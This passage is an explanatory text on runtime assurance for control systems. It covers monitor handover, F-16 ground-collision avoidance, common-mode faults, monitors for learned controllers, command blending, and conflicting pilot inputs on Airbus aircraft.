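If the monitor returns control as soon as the machine is safe, it may soon have to take over again. The drone in the example stopped half a metre from the wall. Even if the advanced controller accelerated towards the wall until the brakes next took effect, the drone would stop within 0.45 metres, so the monitor could return control at once. If the controller did head for the wall again, the monitor would have to take over at the next check, and control could pass back and forth several times.

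Engineers call this *chatter*. It can wear out motors, interrupt other equipment and make the ride unpleasant. One remedy is to require a larger margin for returning control than for taking it. The drone's monitor might take over at 13 metres but return control only beyond 20.

Another option is to *latch* the switch, so that the trusted controller stays in charge until a separate condition is met. Hobbs and colleagues give three examples: a fixed time has passed, the machine has reached a particular position, or a person has approved the return. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be safe and stable before control returns.

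Meeting the conditions on position and movement doesn't show that the advanced controller is working again. If the controller had stopped sending commands or sent nonsense, a cautious monitor would let it send commands for a while without passing them to the motors before returning control. The controller should also plan from the drone's current position, since a plan made before the takeover may no longer make sense.

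### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The US Air Force uses runtime assurance to keep fighter pilots from flying into the ground. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on the F-16 in 2014.

The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. If that path comes too close to the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

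In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The instructor radioed the student three times to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system responded to the aircraft's path, so it did not need to detect that the pilot was unconscious.

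The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, puts the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind. Both organisations helped develop the system, and their counts of saves leave out times when it acted needlessly or too late. Even so, the 2016 case is strong evidence that a simple recovery manoeuvre can work when the pilot cannot respond.

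The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. For example, the system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably turn it off after a single false activation.

In a 1995 study, researchers tested how late the system could safely act by having pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers counted an activation as free of nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Acting that late leaves little room for error in the prediction, so the system adds buffers to the terrain. Pilots can choose smaller buffers for low-level flying, but these give less protection.

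### Faults shared by the monitor and the controller

The guarantee fails if one fault disables both the advanced controller and the parts meant to replace it. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If all the parts run on one computer and its operating system crashes, the trusted controller and the monitor may stop too.

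The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* concludes that an F-16 partly lost power about 11 seconds after take-off in South Korea on May 6, 2023. The pilot's main horizon display then became unreliable without any failure warning, and clouds hid the real horizon. The same electrical fault disabled the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The pilot ejected 710 feet above the ground, and the crash destroyed the $29 million aircraft.

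Auto GCAS is designed not to act if a system it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues explain that bad navigation data might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Shutting down is sensible, but it can remove the protection when the pilot needs it most. Giving the monitor its own sensors and power supply would make this loss of protection less likely.

A monitor's sensor may also fail because of the danger it is meant to detect. Another F-16 crashed in Michigan in December 2020, killing its pilot. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021), the aircraft had a ground warning but no automatic recovery. The warning relied on a radar altimeter on the underside, which could not measure height properly in the aircraft's steep, banked dive, so the pilot would have received no warning. The investigators attributed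 the crash mainly to the pilot's disorientation.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical damage can also invalidate the switching rule, because the machine no longer behaves as the designers assumed. If the drone's brakes lost half their strength and the monitor still acted at 13 metres, the drone could hit the wall at about 7 m/s.

### Learned controllers

Runtime assurance is well suited to controllers trained by machine learning because they are so hard to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that even the backup controller does not need to be verified in advance. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

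The monitor always keeps a recovery plan that has already passed a safety check. For the drone, it would accept a new command only if the backup controller could supply a safe plan for stopping afterwards. Otherwise, the drone would follow the last plan that had passed. A bad backup controller could therefore make the drone stop unnecessarily but could not make it crash, as long as the monitor's model of the drone was correct.

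In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the learned controller also chooses how long to wait before its next command. This saves communication but leaves the machine without correction for longer. The monitor therefore predicts a safety-critical quantity *q*, such as an angle, at the end of the chosen interval *τ*:

predicted q = q + τ × (rate of change) + ½τ² × (acceleration).

If the prediction exceeds a limit, a trusted controller takes over and uses the shortest interval. The limit has to be low enough for that controller to correct the angle. For example, if the controller commands 50 newtons of force per radian and the motor can supply at most 10 newtons, the motor reaches full power at 0.2 radians, so the monitor must intervene before the angle reaches 0.2 radians. The proof covers a simplified, linear model in which the motor stays below full power, so the guarantee is weaker for the real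 machine.

A machine can operate safely and still do the wrong job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* found that safety checks on the vehicle alone were not enough when the commands telling it where to go were faulty.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore adds a check that each command fits the mission. A small test with a pretrained driving network supported the same conclusion. In a handover, the trusted controller may likewise stop a delivery drone safely without completing the delivery.

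#### Blending instead of switching

A monitor can also mix the two controllers' commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested this on a modified F-16 with a system called Guardrails, which calculates

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The value of λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from a limit and rises smoothly to 1 at the edge of the safe region. The pilot therefore loses and regains control gradually, which avoids chatter.

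Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights in September 2024, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both limits.

In a simpler test, Guardrails capped the commanded g-force at 4 g. In the researchers' model, the actual force could not exceed the cap, but in flight it did so by fractions of a g. This shows why a monitor needs a margin even when the model predicts no excess. A human pilot flew all these tests. The method does not depend on who gives the commands, but a learned controller might find combinations of commands that a test pilot would not try.

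### Two pilots with one aircraft

Guardrails can mix commands safely because one program receives both commands and sets the proportions, but mixing is dangerous when two controllers steer independently. If the drone's motors simply added both controllers' commands, full acceleration from one would cancel full braking from the other. The drone would continue at 10 m/s and hit a wall 13 metres away in 1.3 seconds.

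Airbus airliners such as the A320 have a separate sidestick for each pilot. If both pilots move their sticks, the aircraft adds their inputs unless one pilot takes priority by pressing a button. An investigation report quoted in *Sidestick failure*, a post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, describes this happening on an A320 that was breaking off a landing. Both pilots moved their sticks for about 12 seconds. The captain pulled up while the first officer, without realizing it, alternated between neutral and nose-down. The aircraft responded to the sum of their inputs because neither stick had priority.

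Flying's *It Just Doesn't Compute*, a magazine article about the crash of an AirAsia A320, instead describes the result as the average of the two pilots' inputs, not their sum. Equal and opposite inputs cancel out either way, but two half-strength inputs in the same direction add up to a full-strength one, while their average would still be half-strength.

In the AirAsia crash, which killed all 162 people on board, the captain pushed the nose down but did not announce that he was taking control, and he did not hold the priority button long enough to get it. Neither pilot could feel the other's inputs, and neither had effective control.

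The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Dual input alert during A321 go-around following long flare and lateral deviation* describes a clear takeover. The captain of an A321 instinctively moved the sidestick while the first officer was flying, which set off an alert. The captain then pressed the priority button and said "I have control". This made clear who was flying but not which steps remained in the interrupted procedure, and the crew retracted the first stage of the flaps out of order, though without harm.

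Linking the controls mechanically does not remove the problem. *Dual inputs*, by the French accident investigator BEA, describes an aircraft with conventional controls on a flight to Sydney. The captain took hold of the controls without telling the co-pilot, who then made an opposing input. This activated a mechanism that separates the two sets of controls, and the resulting manoeuvre overloaded and badly damaged the tail.

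Automatic monitors can conflict too. One may command a climb away from the ground while another commands a turn away from forbidden airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe one system that deals with the most urgent danger first, which may mean entering the forbidden airspace. A combined system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but developing it costs more and takes longer. In either design, the monitors need a common rule for choosing the manoeuvre before any command reaches the aircraft.
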